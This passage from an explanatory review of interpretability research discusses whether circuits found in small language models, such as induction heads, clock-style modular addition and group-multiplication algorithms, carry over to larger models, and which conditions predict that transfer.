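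Later work has predicted multiple-choice circuits from a smaller model. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), Shao, Cohen and colleagues measured the importance of each component in a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters and learned to translate these measurements into importance scores for a 3-billion-parameter model. They then tested how well the highest-scoring components reproduced the larger model's behaviour. On multiple choice, which they left out when learning the translation, these components achieved 0.48, compared with 0.47 for a standard method applied directly to the larger model and 0.25 for a random translation.

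Accuracy fell when the two models differed more in size, and it was much lower for Qwen2.5. The method could reduce the work of finding circuits, but learning the translation requires running the larger model many times, so the method can't predict the mechanism of a model that researchers can't access.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) covers a larger jump in model size, reporting overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82 between the circuits of Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. It matches connections by how strongly the models' activations correlate, so these figures depend heavily on the quality of the matching.

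Simpler skills can also require a minimum model size. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) found erratic patterns in Pythia 70M and 160M when they completed syllogisms, so someone who studied only those two models would have found nothing to extrapolate. Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B showed similar mechanisms to one another.

### From clock arithmetic to ordinary addition

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They had trained the network only on this task. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network's method to adding hours on a clock.

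On a 12-hour clock, 7 is a turn of 210° and 8 is a turn of 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, so the answer is 3. The network represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa. Combining these for two numbers gives the angle of their sum, for example through the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. It does this for several values of w and adds the scores. A wrong answer may score nearly as high as the right one for one value of w, but it is unlikely to do so for all of them.

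*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked for a similar method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models added whole numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

All three models represented a number as a kind of helix, combining a position along a line with angles on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To test whether GPT-J used this structure, the researchers replaced its representation of a number with a helix fitted to it. The fitted helix raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original representation and 6.13 for a standard compression to the same number of dimensions.

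They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the trigonometric step. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they think this may be because it uses a different type of MLP.

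*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) studied the same three models and argues that they use a "bag of heuristics". On this view, many neurons each apply a simple rule, such as promoting answers in a certain range or with certain digits, and the correct answer gets the most support overall. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents this as a long-standing dispute over whether models use algorithms or pattern matching. The two accounts may partly overlap, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number is part of a circle in one account and a rule about the last digit in the other.

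Even small networks vary in how they do modular addition. Other researchers found one-layer transformers that use what they called the "Pizza" algorithm instead of the clock. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that whether models trained on addition develop periodic representations depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) affects which one the model learns. The paper also notes that earlier studies found periodic patterns without testing whether those patterns separate numbers into distinct groups.

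The most direct test of the toy method uses problems that are modular. Six months after August is February, which a model could compute in one step by adding on a circle of 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B takes two steps. It adds 8 and 6 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition step for days, months and hours.

Toy and language models therefore both seem to represent numbers periodically, and *Close enough?* (2026) describes evidence that several model families do so. But the one language model with results on modular problems did not use the toy networks' one-step method. The toy networks were trained on only one kind of addition, while a language model is trained on many and can reuse a general method for all of them.

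### The same algorithm with different parts

Networks can differ in this way even when they have the same size and training data. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One group consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

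The networks represented each reordering as a matrix and multiplied the two matrices. They then compared the product with each possible answer c by calculating

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, c⁻¹ undoes the combined effect of a and b, so the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible tr. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

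A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. In the simplest set for this group, each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1, depending on whether the reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. This set can rule out half of the answers, but it can't find the correct one by itself. Another set, made of 4 × 4 matrices, can find the correct answer by itself.

In 50 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the networks most often learned these two sets, but some learned others. The number of sets and the order in which they developed also varied. Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm in all seven groups and in both transformers and simpler networks. They interpret these results as evidence for "weak universality", meaning that models share underlying principles, and against "strong universality", meaning that models share the same features and circuits.

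The study included no large models, so it provides no direct evidence about scaling. It is still a useful baseline, because if two runs of the same small network can use different parts, a difference between a small model and a large one is not necessarily due to size.

### Whether the conditions separate successes from failures

The table gives a rough rating of these mechanisms on four conditions that may have helped induction heads carry over to large models. It leaves out the group networks because the study of them included no larger models.

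| Mechanism | Closely tied to predicting ordinary text | Simple circuit | Useful at every size | Forms early | What happened in other or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The role recurs, its importance varies |
| Successor heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Pythia | The role recurs, its importance is unclear |
| Name circuit | Yes | No | Yes, but the smallest Pythia doesn't learn it | Yes, in Pythia | The steps recur in Pythia, the most important heads differ between families |
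| Factual recall | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown | The location and number of important heads vary |
| Multiple choice | Weakly | No | Not in Chinchilla | Unknown | The smaller Chinchilla models lack the skill |
| Clock addition | Weakly | Yes, in toy models | Unclear | No, in toy models | Periodic numbers recur, the one-step method was absent from Llama |

The tie to the training objective is again too broad to single out any mechanism. The mechanisms differ in how often the text they help predict occurs. Repeated phrases and numbered lists are common in ordinary writing, while multiple-choice questions are rare. In practice, this condition is hard to separate from usefulness.

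Simplicity is a poor predictor of whether a mechanism recurs across model sizes. Induction heads and successor heads, the two mechanisms that recur most clearly, are both simple. But the name circuit recurs across Pythia sizes even though it has several steps, and clock addition did not carry over as a whole even though it fits in one layer.

The results best fit the explanation that a mechanism carries over from small models to large ones when it is useful at every size. Answering multiple-choice questions is the clearest example of a skill that isn't useful at every size, and also the clearest case in which small models have no mechanism to carry over. This argument is partly circular, however, because if a small model never learns a skill, for whatever reason, researchers can't find a mechanism for it there.

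Early formation also fits the pattern. Induction heads, successor heads and name movers all formed within roughly the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's training. The pattern also holds for the toy networks, which learned their general method late, after memorising their training examples, and for function-vector heads, which also formed late. But models probably learn common and useful skills early, so early formation may be of little extra help in choosing mechanisms once we know which ones are useful.

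None of the conditions predicts how much a model relies on a mechanism. The three models in Xu's study all solved the year task with 99.6% accuracy, yet removing the heads that attend to the start year lowered one model's accuracy by 69 points and another's by less than 1. Induction heads look typical in this respect, since their role recurs across models while the particular heads and their importance change. They are more unusual in how widely researchers have found them.

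These ratings are also rough judgments made with the results in view, and six mechanisms are too few to test four conditions.

The published record probably makes success look more common than it is. A team that fails to find a mechanism in a large model may not know whether it is absent or their method missed it, and such results are harder to publish. Researchers also tend to pick mechanisms they expect to find. Two of the clearest failures here, the induction-like guess about Chinchilla and the one-step method for months, came from studies that had found a different mechanism to report. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable and reproducible. In studies of model size, that would mean researchers name the mechanism and the models in advance and publish the result even if they find nothing.
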